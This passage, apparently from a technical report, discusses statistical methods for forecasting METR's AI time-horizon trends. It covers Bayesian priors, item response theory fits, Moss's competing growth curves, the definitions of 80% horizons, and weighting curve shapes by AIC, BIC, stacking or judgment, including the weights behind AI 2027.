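Claude Opus 4.6 thus affected the data, the doubling time and the threshold. This is legitimate if each use concerns a different quantity, such as the current level or the growth rate, but it links their errors. If METR's 12-hour measurement was too high, the starting point, the growth rate and perhaps the threshold would all make the forecast date too early. Lowering the threshold from three years to one removes 1.6 doublings, or about six months at four months per doubling. A simulation that draws the three inputs independently would understate how large their combined error could be.

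### Checking a prior

Simulating data from the prior before fitting shows what the prior implies. *Toward a principled Bayesian workflow in cognitive science* (2019) describes how to do this by drawing parameters from the prior, generating a data set from them, and repeating. The simulated data sets form the prior predictive distribution.

Simulating histories from a prior can show that it is absurd even if it looks cautious. A forecaster might give the growth rate a normal prior with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1 doubling a month, thinking this vague enough to be harmless. The horizon would shrink in half the simulated histories. In about 16% of them, it would double more than 36 times in 36 months, growing from one minute to over 130,000 years.

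The same check shows whether the prior and the data agree. Under the seven-month prior with a standard deviation of 0.03, the simulated slopes have a standard deviation of √(0.03² + 0.022²) = 0.037. The actual slope of 0.250 is 2.9 standard deviations above the prior's center, and only about one simulated series in 500 would grow that fast. This is a serious conflict, but it doesn't widen the posterior interval, whose width depends only on the precisions of the prior and the data. The interval runs from 4.04 to 5.6 months, which excludes both the prior's central estimate of seven months and the data's estimate of 4.0.

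The result of such a conflict depends on the shape of the prior. A t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom and the same center and scale has heavier tails, so it pulls the estimate less when the data are far from its center. The estimated doubling time is then about 4.3 months instead of 4.7. If the forecaster instead treats the scatter as unknown, the likelihood has the heavier tails and the estimate moves toward the prior. With so few models, forecasters should find out why the prior and data disagree before combining them. The prior may describe an earlier period, or the newest horizons may be too high.

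The other basic check is to rerun the analysis with different priors. Korenblit did this in a refit of METR's task data. A statistician who works with METR suggested that estimated human task times were noisier than Korenblit had assumed, so Korenblit raised the prior on that noise from 0.8 to 1.25 log-minutes, and the results changed little. Such a test checks sensitivity only to the prior it varies. Anyone forecasting dates should at least vary the center and width of the prior on the growth rate, and the prior on curvature if the model has one.

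### Priors in published forecasts

Some published AI forecasts state a distribution for the growth rate without updating it by Bayes' rule. The forecast behind the scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, drew its current doubling time from a log-normal distribution with a median of 4.5 months and an 80% interval of 2.5 to 9 months. This distribution would get only about 3% of the weight as a prior in a regression on the ten-model example, but the forecast used it as a direct input to a simulation, where it alone determined the doubling time. To judge how much a stated distribution influences a forecast, readers need to know whether the calculation updates it, as well as how wide it is.

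The AI Futures Project used judgment to revise its doubling times in response to new measurements. Kokotajlo shortened his estimate from 5.5 to 4 months, which raises the growth rate by 38%, from 0.182 to 0.25 doublings a month. Together with the other changes in the update, this moved his median for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. Lifland's median moved from early 2032 to mid-2030. Kinniment and colleagues reported a doubling time of 3.6 months in November, shorter than either forecaster's revised median doubling time.

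### Stabilizing a fit or disguising an opinion

A prior is most useful when the data alone allow absurd results. *Specifying Prior Distributions in Reliability Applications* (2022) recommends weakly informative priors for small data sets, because flat ones can leave probability on extreme values. With only the four newest models in the example, the flat prior leaves a 5.4% chance that the growth rate is zero or negative, so the 95% interval for the crossing date has no upper end. A normal prior with mean 0.2 and standard deviation 0.1 cuts that chance to about 0.3% and gives the interval a finite end. Few forecasters would object to this prior, since it mainly makes a decline in AI capabilities unlikely. The 95% interval for the doubling time is still wide, at roughly 3 to 13 months.

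Yet under the normal approximation, this mild prior gets 44% of the weight when the forecaster uses four models, compared with 5% when they use all ten. Gelman, Simpson and Betancourt (2017), in *The prior can generally only be understood in the context of the likelihood*, argue that a prior's influence can only be judged together with the data model. A prior that is weakly informative in one analysis can be strong in another with less data.

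Readers may mistake the result for a measurement. "A doubling time of 4.7 months, estimated from ten models" sounds like a finding about the models, but the models alone give 4.0 months, and more than a third of the weight comes from the forecaster's prior opinion. That opinion may be well founded and still be out of date. A forecaster with a firm seven-month prior would have discounted the six data points behind METR's early suggestion of a speed-up and missed a change that later measurements confirmed. The same prior would have prevented an overreaction if the six points had been a fluke. A forecaster can show readers which part comes from the models by printing the flat-prior interval beside the posterior interval and stating how many models would carry the same weight as the prior.

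## Bayesian models fitted to individual task results

The regressions so far use a single, previously estimated horizon for each AI model, whereas a joint model uses the individual task successes and failures. It simultaneously estimates the difficulty of every task, the ability of every AI model and the trend in ability, so uncertainty about the tasks carries through to the growth rate and the crossing date.

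### Item response theory

Students' percentage scores on an exam depend on how hard the questions happen to be. Item response theory, a family of methods from educational testing, estimates each student's ability and each question's difficulty together. Many versions also estimate each question's discrimination, which is how sharply it separates strong students from weak ones.

For AI trends, the AI models are the students and METR's tasks are the questions. A simple joint model has three levels:

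attempts: P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−kᵢ(θⱼ − δᵢ)))

tasks: δᵢ = log₂ tᵢ + uᵢ, where uᵢ ~ Normal(0, σ_u²)

AI models: θⱼ = a + bxⱼ + vⱼ, where vⱼ ~ Normal(0, σ_v²)

Here θⱼ is the ability of AI model j, xⱼ is its release date, δᵢ is the difficulty of task i, kᵢ is the task's discrimination and tᵢ is the time the task takes a human. In doublings, uᵢ is how much harder the task is for AI than expected from its length, and vⱼ is how far the AI model lies above the trend. On a task of average difficulty for its length, the chance of success is 50% when θⱼ equals log₂ tᵢ. Ability is therefore the base-2 logarithm of the 50% horizon, and b is the growth rate in doublings per month.

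METR's usual method has a similar first level, but the steepness varies by AI model rather than by task. The method also sets every uᵢ to zero and fits the trend afterwards in a separate regression.

The crossing dates come from posterior draws, as in the simpler Bayesian regression, but each draw contains a full set of difficulties and abilities as well as a trend line.

### Thousands of attempts, few abilities

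In a joint model, uncertainty about a task's difficulty carries into the ability estimates of every AI model that attempted it, so the fit accounts for the error those estimates share. The trend also gives less weight to AI models with uncertain abilities. The weight of model j is roughly proportional to 1/(σ_v² + mⱼ²), where mⱼ is the standard deviation of its measurement error.

The trend also affects the ability estimates. Suppose that AI models' true horizons scatter around the line by 0.62 doublings, and that a new model's measured horizon is one doubling above it, with a measurement error of 0.9 doublings. The joint model gives the measurement only 0.62² ÷ (0.62² + 0.9²), or 32% of the weight, and puts the new model about a third of a doubling above the line. If the trend has the wrong shape, it pulls the horizon estimates for the newest models in the wrong direction.

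A complete table of Nguyen and Fithian's 228 tasks and 26 AI models would hold about 47,000 results if each model attempted each task eight times. Those results provide a lot of information about the tasks, but the growth rate is estimated from only 26 abilities, one for each model.

In the invented ten-model example, more testing would help only a little. Suppose that task error independently contributes 0.51 doublings of scatter to each horizon. The total scatter is 0.8 doublings and the squares add, so real differences between AI models contribute 0.62. Unlimited tasks and attempts would remove the task error and cut the standard error of the growth rate from 0.022 to 0.017. The 95% interval for the doubling time would narrow only from 3.3–5.0 months to 3.5–4.7 months.

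Leaving out vⱼ makes the interval too narrow, because the fit treats every attempt as direct evidence about the line. In the same example, the reported standard error would be 0.014, and a nominal 95% interval would contain the true growth rate about 79% of the time. Even with vⱼ, the three-level fit still treats AI models from one developer as independent.

Repeated attempts by the same AI model at the same task cause a similar problem. Nguyen and Fithian add a correlation ρ between these attempts, which reduces the weight of model-task pairs with many attempts. If ρ were 0.5, eight attempts would count as 8 ÷ (1 + 7 × 0.5), or about 1.8, independent attempts.

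### Moss's four curves

In early 2026, Jonas Moss's *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fitted a joint model of this kind to data from METR's 228-task suite. The latest AI model in the data was GPT-5.2, from December 2025. METR had remeasured 14 AI models on that suite in January 2026, so the trend is fitted to roughly that many.

Moss found that tasks of the same length vary widely in difficulty. One standard deviation in difficulty is equivalent to a factor of 4.7 in human time, and two are equivalent to a factor of about 23. A 10-minute task that is two standard deviations harder than average for its length is therefore as hard for AI as a typical task of nearly four hours.

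Moss kept the levels for attempts and tasks the same and tried four shapes for the trend in ability:

- **Linear**, with two parameters, which makes the time horizon grow exponentially.
- **Quadratic**, with three, which lets growth speed up steadily.
- **Power law**, also with three, which can bend either way and includes the straight line as a special case.
- **Saturating**, with four, an S-curve that levels off at a ceiling.

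With the linear trend, the doubling time was 4.3 months, with a 95% credible interval of 3.7 to 5.1. Although the model was fitted to thousands of individual task results, that interval is only slightly narrower than the one from the ten invented horizons.

The fits gave these dates for a 50% horizon of one month and of 125 years:

| Trend in ability | One month: mean | One month: 95% interval | 125 years: mean | 125 years: 95% interval |
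|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 2028-09 | 2028-03 to 2029-05 | 2032-07 | 2031-06 to 2033-10 |
| Quadratic | 2027-11 | 2027-03 to 2028-10 | 2029-12 | 2028-07 to 2032-03 |
| Power law | 2028-01 | 2027-05 to 2029-01 | 2030-06 | 2028-12 to 2033-01 |

The saturating curve almost never reaches either threshold, because it levels off too soon. The linear and quadratic curves give mean dates for reaching the thresholds that are 10 months apart at one month and 31 months apart at 125 years. Each interval assumes that its curve is correct, so none includes the uncertainty about which curve to use. A forecaster who wants a single range has to weight the curves.

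The linear model's dates look later than a doubling time of 4.3 months would imply. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 320 minutes in November 2025. If that doubled every 4.3 months, it would reach a month of work (167 hours) in about September 2027, six months before the linear interval begins. Moss may count a month as 730 calendar hours, which would add nine months. The fitted line may also be below the horizons of the strongest AI models, because Moss used all the available models rather than only those that set records.

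### Why the curves score the same

Moss compared the curves by their expected log predictive density (ELPD). This is the sum of the log probabilities that a fit gives to results it has not seen, estimated by leaving results out. The four curves' scores differed by at most about six points. The Brier score, the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the outcome, was 0.067 for all four.

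A near-tie is likely because this score normally leaves out only one result at a time. The AI model's results on many other tasks remain, and they mostly determine its ability, whichever curve is fitted through the abilities. A more demanding test would leave out the newest AI models altogether and predict their results from the older ones, but only a few such tests are possible with about 14 AI models.

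In the power-law fit, the posterior favored exponents above one, so Moss found no support for growth slower than exponential.

Moss also tried a curve that reaches infinity on a finite date. METR's January note gives a reason to consider such a curve: an artificial general intelligence would arguably have an infinite time horizon, so growth must eventually become faster than exponential. The posterior for the date of that singularity did not move from its prior, so curves that reach infinity in different years must fit the existing results about equally well, and an interval from this fit would only reflect the prior.

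Coding assistants chose the priors for all these fits. Moss thought them reasonable and did not test others, expecting the amount of data to make the choice unimportant. That is fair for the scatter between tasks, which is estimated from hundreds of tasks. But the curvature of the trend depends on about 14 abilities, so its prior could matter much more.

### Older models and a kink

Thomas Kwa replied to Moss that METR's data go back to GPT-2 in 2019 and that most of the curved shapes would fit the early years poorly. Kwa guessed that a straight line and a slightly accelerating power law would fit the whole period best. If so, data from the older AI models would rule out some of the earliest dates.

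Moss then refitted the curves to the old and new results together. This meant combining two task suites, because METR (2026) had not remeasured any AI model from before 2023 on the new suite. The scores were even closer this time, within about three points of each other.

The AI models from before Claude 3.5 Sonnet put a visible kink in the trend, which a single smooth curve fitted poorly. Two straight lines joined at a break might fit better, but Moss did not try them on the combined data because the computations are slow. Moss also doubted that such early AI models help much in a forecast. If the kink is real, the growth rate after it matters most, and only the newer AI models can show that rate.

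### Disagreement over 80% horizons

When tasks of equal length differ in difficulty, an "80% horizon" can mean two things. Moss calls it *typical* if it describes a task of average difficulty for its length, and *marginal* if it describes a task picked at random from those of that length. The two agree at 50% success, because the easy and hard tasks balance. At 80%, the marginal horizon is shorter, because an easier-than-average task can raise the chance of success by at most 20 percentage points, while a harder one can lower it by up to 80.

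For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Moss's linear fit gave a typical 80% horizon of 21 minutes and a marginal one of 0.8 minutes, while METR had reported about 15. The choice of definition also moves the forecast:

| Trend in ability | One month at 80%, typical: mean and 95% interval | One month at 80%, marginal: mean and 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 2029-02 (2028-07 to 2029-10) | 2030-10 (2029-12 to 2031-10) |
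| Quadratic | 2028-02 (2027-05 to 2029-02) | 2029-01 (2027-12 to 2030-08) |
| Power law | 2028-04 (2027-08 to 2029-06) | 2029-06 (2028-05 to 2031-02) |

With the linear trend, the marginal date is 20 months later at both one month and 125 years, because the definition changes the level of the line but not its slope.

Scatter in difficulty alone seems too small to explain the gap between the two horizons. If every AI model always passed tasks below its ability and failed those above it, 80% success would require a horizon only 0.84 standard deviations shorter, a factor of about 3.7, but Moss's two figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet differ by a factor of 26. The rest of the gap probably comes from other parts of the fit, such as discrimination that varies between tasks.

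Alex Barry, a statistician who does some work with METR, had built a separate Bayesian model that also used the marginal definition. It gave recent AI models 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's, mostly within METR's error bars. For what was probably Claude Opus 4.5, Kwa compared about 5 minutes by Moss's marginal definition with 42 minutes by METR's method. Barry's and Moss's Bayesian models of METR's results may therefore differ by more than a factor of ten at 80% success.

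Barry suspected that the difference came from tasks whose human times are estimates. Moss used one scatter term for all tasks, so errors in the estimates count as differences in difficulty, whereas Barry treated measured and estimated times separately. Barry recalled that, for tasks with both, only about 60% of the estimates were within a factor of three of the measured times. If the errors are log-normal, their standard deviation is about a factor of 3.7. Errors of that size would account for about 70% of the variance that Moss attributes to difficulty among the 29% of tasks with estimated times, and about a fifth of it across all tasks.

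Kwa and Barry also argued that METR's own horizons are closer to the marginal kind. METR fits each logistic curve to easy and hard tasks together, so the scatter in difficulty makes the curve shallower and shortens the 80% horizon. Moss agreed that METR's horizons are not typical but was not convinced that they are marginal.

In its March note on modeling choices, METR (2026) judged that 80% horizons should perhaps be about 20% longer, but could not rule out any increase from zero to 50%. This correction is small and in the opposite direction from Moss's.

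### Human times treated as exact

Moss warns that all the credible intervals are too narrow because the fits treat each task's human time as exactly known. The public data give only an average for each task, not the individual attempts. A fuller model would add a level that treats the true human time as unknown and the recorded times as noisy measurements of it. Moss thinks this could matter a lot.

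A systematic error of a factor of 2.3 probably matters little for the growth rate, since the doubling time was robust in ErnestScribbler's analysis. It matters more for the crossing date. Moss's linear interval for one-month tasks extends from six months before the mean to eight months after it, and ErnestScribbler's systematic error would shift the date by about five months in either direction.

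### How difficulty rises with human time

Moss assumed that average difficulty rises in a straight line with log human time, and judged from the residuals that there was not much curvature. Nguyen and Fithian tested this assumption in October 2026 by replacing the straight line with a spline, a flexible curve that here could only rise:

δᵢ = f(log₂ tᵢ) + family effect + uᵢ

The family effect allows for related tasks that are all unusually easy or hard. The fitted curve is close to linear except for a plateau between 2 and 30 minutes.

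To check the curve, they divided the 79 task families into five groups and predicted the results in each group from a fit to the other four. The curved versions did better than METR's best logistic version on all 12 of their accuracy measures. Most of the gain came from AI models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, around the time of GPT-4. For the strongest AI models, the curved and straight versions nearly coincide.

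In its March note, METR expected that Bayesian models and models with varying difficulty would leave the horizons inside the existing intervals. That has held up fairly well for the newest AI models, but the horizons of some AI models in the middle group moved outside their intervals.

*BRIDGE* (2026), a similar joint analysis of several benchmarks, reports instead that difficulty rises linearly with log human time, with a doubling time of about six months. A trend that is linear overall could still include a local plateau, which is easy to miss in noisy data. If difficulty were completely flat from 2 to 30 minutes, it would differ from a straight line through the middle of that range by at most about two doublings, which is less than one standard deviation of the scatter that Moss found.

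The plateau matters for a trend in log time because a steady rise in ability no longer produces a steady rise in the log horizon. If an AI model's horizon is the task length whose difficulty equals its ability, then

growth rate of horizon = growth rate of ability ÷ slope of f

Suppose ability rises by 0.25 units a month and the slope of f is normally 1, but 0.25 on a plateau between 2 and 30 minutes. The horizon then doubles every month on the plateau, so it rises from 2 to 30 minutes in about four months instead of nearly 16. A forecaster who fitted a line mainly to AI models on the plateau would report a large speed-up, although ability had improved at a constant rate.

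METR's published horizons do not show this jump because its logistic curves assume a linear relationship. Nguyen and Fithian found that, after rescaling, METR's log horizons match their ability estimates almost exactly (R² = 0.996). METR's linear trend may therefore describe ability better than it describes human time.

This leaves past growth in ability unchanged, but it makes dates for long tasks less certain. METR's longest tasks take people 30 hours, and there are no data on how difficulty rises beyond that. In the ten-model example, the horizon reaches 30 hours after 7.6 months. If f keeps a slope of 1, the horizon reaches 167 hours after 17.5 months. It reaches 167 hours after 12.6 months if the slope halves beyond 30 hours, and after 27.4 months if the slope doubles. That range is nearly as wide as Fieller's 95% interval of 11.2 to 27.0 months, which does not include this uncertainty.

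### Capability indexes and the November 2026 update

Forecasters can avoid the conversion to human time by tracking ability on its own scale. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) does this by combining many benchmarks. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) describes a version with better-justified uncertainty estimates and direct comparisons between AI models.

A joint posterior can be used to compare AI models more precisely than separate error bars. If two models' ability estimates each have a standard deviation of 0.5 and their errors have a correlation of 0.75, the difference between them has a standard deviation of 0.35, compared with 0.71 if the errors were independent. Two models can therefore have overlapping intervals even when one is clearly stronger. However, an index has no natural equivalent of a month of work, so a forecaster still has to decide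 which score would matter.

METR's November 2026 update includes both time horizons and a capability index, MCI. Kinniment and colleagues have separate appendices on task difficulty and human timings, on diagnostics for the horizons, and on the model behind the index. Their doubling time of 3.6 months is just below Moss's interval of 3.7 to 5.1 months. This is only weak evidence that growth sped up during 2026, because the tasks had changed and the newer estimate is also uncertain. If its uncertainty were proportionally as large as Moss's, its interval would be about 3.1 to 4.3 months and would overlap the earlier one.

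If a month is 167 hours, the new measurements favor Moss's quadratic curve over the linear one. The date extrapolated earlier from the figures of Kinniment and colleagues is then September 2027, which is inside the quadratic interval for one-month tasks and before the linear interval. If a month is 730 hours, the extrapolated date is about April 2028, which is inside both intervals.

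## Averaging across curve shapes with explicit weights

An interval from a single curve leaves out how much the date depends on the choice of curve. For example, Moss's exponential and quadratic curves give dates 31 months apart for 125-year tasks. Averaging keeps several curves and gives each a weight, so the differences between them widen the range of dates.

In the invented ten-model example, suppose a quadratic fit reduces the sum of squared residuals by 30% relative to the straight line. If the curve bends upward, growth speeds up from 0.13 doublings a month at the first release to 0.37 at the last, and the curve reaches 167 hours after 9.3 months, compared with 17.5 for the straight line. This is earlier than any value in the line's 95% interval of 11.2 to 27.0 months. If the curve bends downward by the same amount, it would peak at about 12 hours and never reach the threshold.

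Choosing the curve after looking at the data can also give intervals poor coverage. *Two sources of poor coverage of confidence intervals after model selection* (2017) distinguishes between the harm done by choosing a wrong model and the harm done by using the same data to choose the model and compute the interval. Splitting the data helps only with the second, and with ten AI models it leaves five for choosing the curve and five for computing the interval. Averaging across curves should help with the first.

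### Weights from the fit

The most common weights come from scores that add a penalty for complexity to a measure of misfit. Let RSS be the sum of squared residuals, n the number of AI models, and k the number of quantities the fit estimates, including the scatter. The line has k = 3 and the quadratic k = 4. The scores are

AIC = n ln(RSS/n) + 2k

AICc = AIC + 2k(k + 1) / (n − k − 1)

BIC = n ln(RSS/n) + k ln n

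Lower is better. If Δⱼ is the gap between curve j's score and the lowest score, then

weight of curve j = exp(−Δⱼ/2) / Σ exp(−Δ/2)

where the sum runs over all the curves. AIC, the Akaike information criterion, estimates how well a fitted curve would predict a fresh data set from the same source, so it favors predictive accuracy. That estimate is too optimistic in small samples, and AICc corrects it. BIC, the Bayesian information criterion, approximates the probability of the data under each curve. Its penalty grows with the sample size, so with plenty of data it favors the simplest curve that fits adequately.

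In the example, the quadratic lowers the first term of each score by 3.57 (10 × ln 0.7 = −3.57). Its extra parameter adds 2 points to AIC, 2.3 to BIC and 6 to AICc.

| Ten-model example (invented) | AIC | BIC | AICc |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of quadratic if it removes 30% of squared residuals | 69% | 65% | 23% |
| Removal needed to draw level with the line | 18% | 21% | 45% |
| Weight of quadratic if it removes nothing | 27% | 24% | 5% |
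| How often quadratic leads when the true trend is a line | 25% | 22% | 5% |

The choice between AIC and its small-sample version, AICc, determines which curve gets more weight here. AICc seems the better guide to whether the bend is real, because even if the true trend were straight with independent normal scatter, a quadratic would reduce the residual sum of squares by 30% or more in about one data set in eight. AIC also gives the quadratic more than a quarter of the weight when the squared term explains nothing.

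### Weights from priors, held-out predictions and judgment

A fully Bayesian weight uses the marginal likelihood, which is the probability of the data under a curve after averaging over the prior for its parameters:

p(data | curve) = ∫ p(data | parameters, curve) p(parameters | curve) d(parameters)

Each curve's weight is proportional to this probability times the forecaster's prior probability for the curve. A curve gets more weight if the prior on its parameters puts a lot of probability near what happened. A very vague prior lowers the weight because it spreads probability over many histories that did not happen.

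The quadratic's weight therefore depends heavily on the width of the prior on curvature. In the example, the estimated change in growth rate between the first and last release is 0.24 doublings a month. Suppose the forecaster gives the two curves equal prior probabilities, treats the scatter as known to be 0.8 doublings, and centers the prior for that change on zero. A prior standard deviation of 0.05 gives the quadratic a weight of 52%, and 0.2 gives it 56%. Increasing the standard deviation to 1 cuts the weight to 33%, and increasing it to 10 cuts the weight to 5%, so a forecaster who chose a very wide prior to be neutral about curvature would nearly rule out the quadratic.

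Stacking chooses the weights directly from held-out predictions. The forecaster leaves out one data point at a time, asks each curve for the probability density of the missing value, and finds the non-negative weights, summing to one, that maximize

Σᵢ ln( Σⱼ wⱼ pⱼ(yᵢ | the other data) )

This favors a good combination of curves over a good single curve. A curve that is mediocre on average can get weight if it predicts points that the others miss. With ten AI models, the sum has only ten terms, so one unusual model can change the weights a lot.

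The forecaster also has to decide what to hold out. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) compared success curves for individual AI models by holding out one task family at a time, so that the curves were not tested on tasks related to those they were fitted to. A logistic curve with the same steepness for every AI model predicted best, so estimating a separate steepness for each one apparently added more noise than accuracy. For a trend, the closest equivalent is to predict the newest AI models' results from those of older ones, the more demanding test suggested earlier for Moss's curves.

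Held-out scores can also mislead when a forecaster turns them into weights mechanically. In *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, Moss treated a gap of about six points between the curves' scores as a tie. Weights proportional to the exponential of the score would favor the best curve 400 to 1, even though the gap is itself an uncertain estimate.

The last source of weights is stated judgment, in which the forecaster writes down a probability for each shape. The forecaster can consider arguments that the data do not contain, for instance about whether long tasks demand new skills, but nothing in the calculation corrects a bad guess.

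### The variance of an average

Suppose curve j has weight wⱼ and gives a date with mean mⱼ and variance vⱼ, and let m̄ be the weighted mean date. Then

variance of the average = Σ wⱼvⱼ + Σ wⱼ(mⱼ − m̄)²

The first sum is the uncertainty within the curves and the second is the disagreement between them. A single-curve interval omits the second entirely.

The next table uses Moss's dates to show how much this can matter. It gives equal weights to the exponential curve (Moss's linear trend in ability) and the quadratic, treating each 95% interval as 3.92 standard deviations wide.

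| Exponential and quadratic at equal weights | One-month tasks | 125-year tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Variance within the exponential, months² | 12.8 | 51 |
| Variance within the quadratic, months² | 23.5 | 126 |
| Average variance within curves, months² | 18.1 | 88.5 |
| Gap between the mean dates | 10 months | 31 months |
| Variance between curves, months² | 25 | 240 |
| Share of variance between curves | 58% | 73% |
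| Standard deviation of the average | 6.6 months | 18.1 months |

At higher thresholds, a larger share of the variance comes from differences between the curves, because the curves keep diverging. Collecting more task results would shrink the variance within each curve, but the variance between curves would fall only if the new data changed the weights or brought the curves' dates closer together.

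### Percentiles from the mixture

The variance alone does not give a good interval, because the combined distribution need not be bell-shaped. A safer method is to pick a curve at random according to the weights, draw a date from that curve's distribution, repeat thousands of times, and sort the dates. The dates then follow a mixture of the separate distributions.

For 125-year tasks, the mixture has two peaks, near December 2029 and July 2032. Its mean, in spring 2031, is close to the least likely point between the peaks, so reporting only the mean would give a date that neither curve favors. For one-month tasks, the curves overlap enough that the earlier peak is little more than a shoulder.

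For 125-year tasks, the 95% interval from the mixture runs from about late 2028 to mid-2033. Averaging the ends of the separate intervals instead gives about January 2030 to January 2033. That three-year width is the average of the two intervals' widths, so it omits the disagreement between the curves, which the average was meant to include.

Curves that never reach the threshold also keep their weight, and their draws are counted as "never". If all four of Moss's curves had equal weights, the saturating curve would put nearly 25% of the probability on "never" for one-month tasks, so the 80% and 95% intervals would have no upper end. The median would be about June 2028, compared with March 2028 without the saturating curve.

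The same approach works in the invented example without simulation. For each date, the forecaster calculates each curve's chance of being above 167 hours and takes the weighted average. The interval runs from the date when that average reaches 2.5% to the date when it reaches 97.5%.

| Curve or weights, ten-model example (invented) | Weight of quadratic | Median, months after last release | 95% interval, months |
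|---|---|---|---|
| Line only | 0% | 17.5 | 11.2 to 27.0 |
| AICc | 23% | 16.5 | 6.0 to 27.1 |
| BIC | 65% | 11.8 | 4.8 to 27.4 |
| AIC | 69% | 11.4 | 4.7 to 27.5 |
| Quadratic only | 100% | 9.3 | 4.3 to 28.7 |

Even a 23% weight on the quadratic moves the early end of the interval from 11.2 months to 6.0. Raising the weight to 69% moves that end only about one more month but makes the median five months earlier. The late end hardly changes because the quadratic's interval is wide and ends nearly as late as the line's. Like the earlier intervals for the fitted line, these ranges leave out the scatter of new AI models and any change in the trend after the last data point.

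### The start year as a hidden choice of shape

Forecasters who say they fit only an exponential have often still made a choice about curve shape by choosing where the data begin. In January 2026, METR published doubling times for three periods. The longest series combines old-suite measurements of models from before 2023 with new-suite measurements of later models. METR noted that this combined trend had the same doubling time as before but looked slightly less straight.

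The next table uses each doubling time to project forward from Claude Opus 4.5, which had a horizon of 320 minutes in November 2025. The dates are rough because the projections start from a single AI model rather than from each fitted line.

| Models in the fit | Doubling time, days | Date of 167-hour horizon | Horizon after one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 onward, stitched | 196 | July 2028 | 19 hours |
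| 2023 onward | 131 (107 to 161) | September 2027 | 37 hours |
| 2024 onward | 89 | February 2027 | 92 hours |

The middle row's interval excludes the doubling times in the other two rows. If the three start years had equal weights, the standard deviation between their dates would be about seven months. The published interval for models since 2023 corresponds to a standard deviation of only about two months.

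Fitting a trend only to data from 2024 onward amounts to choosing a broken line with its break at the start of 2024 and giving that curve all the weight. AIC scores are comparable only when both fits use the same data, so they can't be used to compare this fit with one that starts in 2019. A fair comparison fits the straight and broken lines to the whole series and counts the second slope and the break date as extra parameters. With ten AI models, the broken line would need a sum of squared residuals 78% lower than the straight line's to match its AICc score. If the forecaster had fixed the break date before seeing the data, a 45% reduction would be enough.

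Someone may still have good reasons for a late start. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* linked the faster pace since 2024 to the scaling up of reinforcement learning, which trains AI models by rewarding successful attempts. It also noted that the Epoch Capabilities Index began rising about twice as fast in early 2024. Its best guess was that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a large share of computing budgets and could no longer grow so quickly. That forecast has a third shape, fast for a few years and then slow again, which no fit to the data up to 2025 could have produced.

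Later measurements don't show which start year was best. In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues reported 27 hours on harder tasks, which is between the predictions of the two slower trends. But their doubling time of 3.6 months, or about 110 days, is between those of the two faster trends and gives no sign of a slowdown so far.

### Evidence for and against faster-than-exponential growth

METR has defended the plain exponential, reporting on its measurements page that it fitted much better than a linear or hyperbolic trend for AI models released between early 2019 and March 2025. A linear trend adds the same number of minutes to the horizon each month, and a hyperbolic trend reaches infinity on a finite date. METR also rejects a logistic curve, which levels off, because growth has shown no sign of slowing and because the early part of a logistic curve looks exponential, so small changes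 in the data would give very different ceilings.

*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* reaches a less clear result with AICc, giving the exponential a weight of 0.55 and a hyperbolic curve 0.45 for METR's 50% horizon, an AICc difference of only 0.4 points. One likely reason for the contrast is that it excludes GPT-2 and GPT-3 as outliers, on the grounds that METR had to test them in unusual ways. Excluding them also makes the fit start in a later year. The paper's author warns that the weights are sensitive to which points the fit includes.

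The same post makes a stronger case for hyperbolic growth in a different quantity. It defines a human-relative horizon as the longest task on which an AI model is still more reliable than the people METR timed. If the log-odds of success fall in a straight line with log task length, with intercept α and steepness β, the two lines meet at

log horizon = (α_AI − α_human) / (β_AI − β_human)

As the AI model's steepness approaches the human value, the denominator goes to zero and the horizon goes to infinity. This is a reason to expect a hyperbolic shape before looking at any trend. The hyperbolic curve has an AICc weight of 0.99.

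Then METR measured Claude Opus 4.5, whose steepness of 0.40 was close to the human 0.38. Its human-relative horizon was 444 billion minutes, or more than 800,000 years, compared with 440 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The post does not take that figure literally. METR thinks its participants had weak incentives, so the human success rate on 16-hour tasks could be 50% instead of the fitted 22%. In that case, Claude Opus 4.5's horizon would be 36 minutes, slightly below GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's under the same assumption. A weight of 0.99 accounts for scatter around the curve but not for uncertainty in the human line, which affects the answer much more.

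Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, objects to the whole dispute because claims about the shape of growth need an interval scale, on which each unit means the same amount of improvement, and AI capability has no such scale. The objection does not affect a forecast of when METR's measured horizon will reach a given number of hours. But it does mean that a weight for exponential growth in time horizons is weak evidence about the shape of progress on another measure. The AI Futures Project, for example, expects horizons to grow faster than exponentially with effective compute while the Epoch Capabilities Index rises in a straight line.

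The newest evidence of acceleration is hard for outsiders to weigh. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR made the estimate Mowshowitz reported, that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as before. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations. A forecaster can reasonably give faster growth more weight because of this assessment, but cannot calculate how much more.

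### The weights in AI 2027 and its successor

The forecast behind *AI 2027* is a well-known example of weights set by judgment. In *Timelines Forecast*, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) extended METR's 80% horizon from 15 minutes to the level they thought a superhuman coder would need. Lifland's central value for that level was ten years and Jurkovic's was a month and a half. Each assigned probabilities to three curve shapes. The months in the table are based on their central doubling time of 4.5 months and 2,000 working hours in a year. These figures leave out the forecast's other adjustments, including faster progress as AI takes over research.

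| Shape | Each doubling takes | Lifland's weight | Jurkovic's weight | Months to a 1.5-month horizon | Months to a 10-year horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster than exponential | 10% less time than the last | 45% | 40% | 29 | 37 |
| Exponential | The same time | 45% | 50% | 45 | 73 |
| Slower than exponential | 10% more time than the last | 10% | 10% | 71 | 168 |

Lifland and Jurkovic give the curve shapes almost the same weights, but the choice of shape affects Lifland's forecast much more because its threshold is much higher. The full simulations gave both a median of 2027, with 80% intervals of 2025 to 2039 for Lifland and 2025 to 2033 for Jurkovic.

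They gave two main reasons for the weight on faster growth. METR had found an early sign of a speed-up in 2024, and for people, going from one-month to two-month tasks seems a smaller step than going from one-day to two-day tasks. They were unsure whether the second reason carries over to AI.

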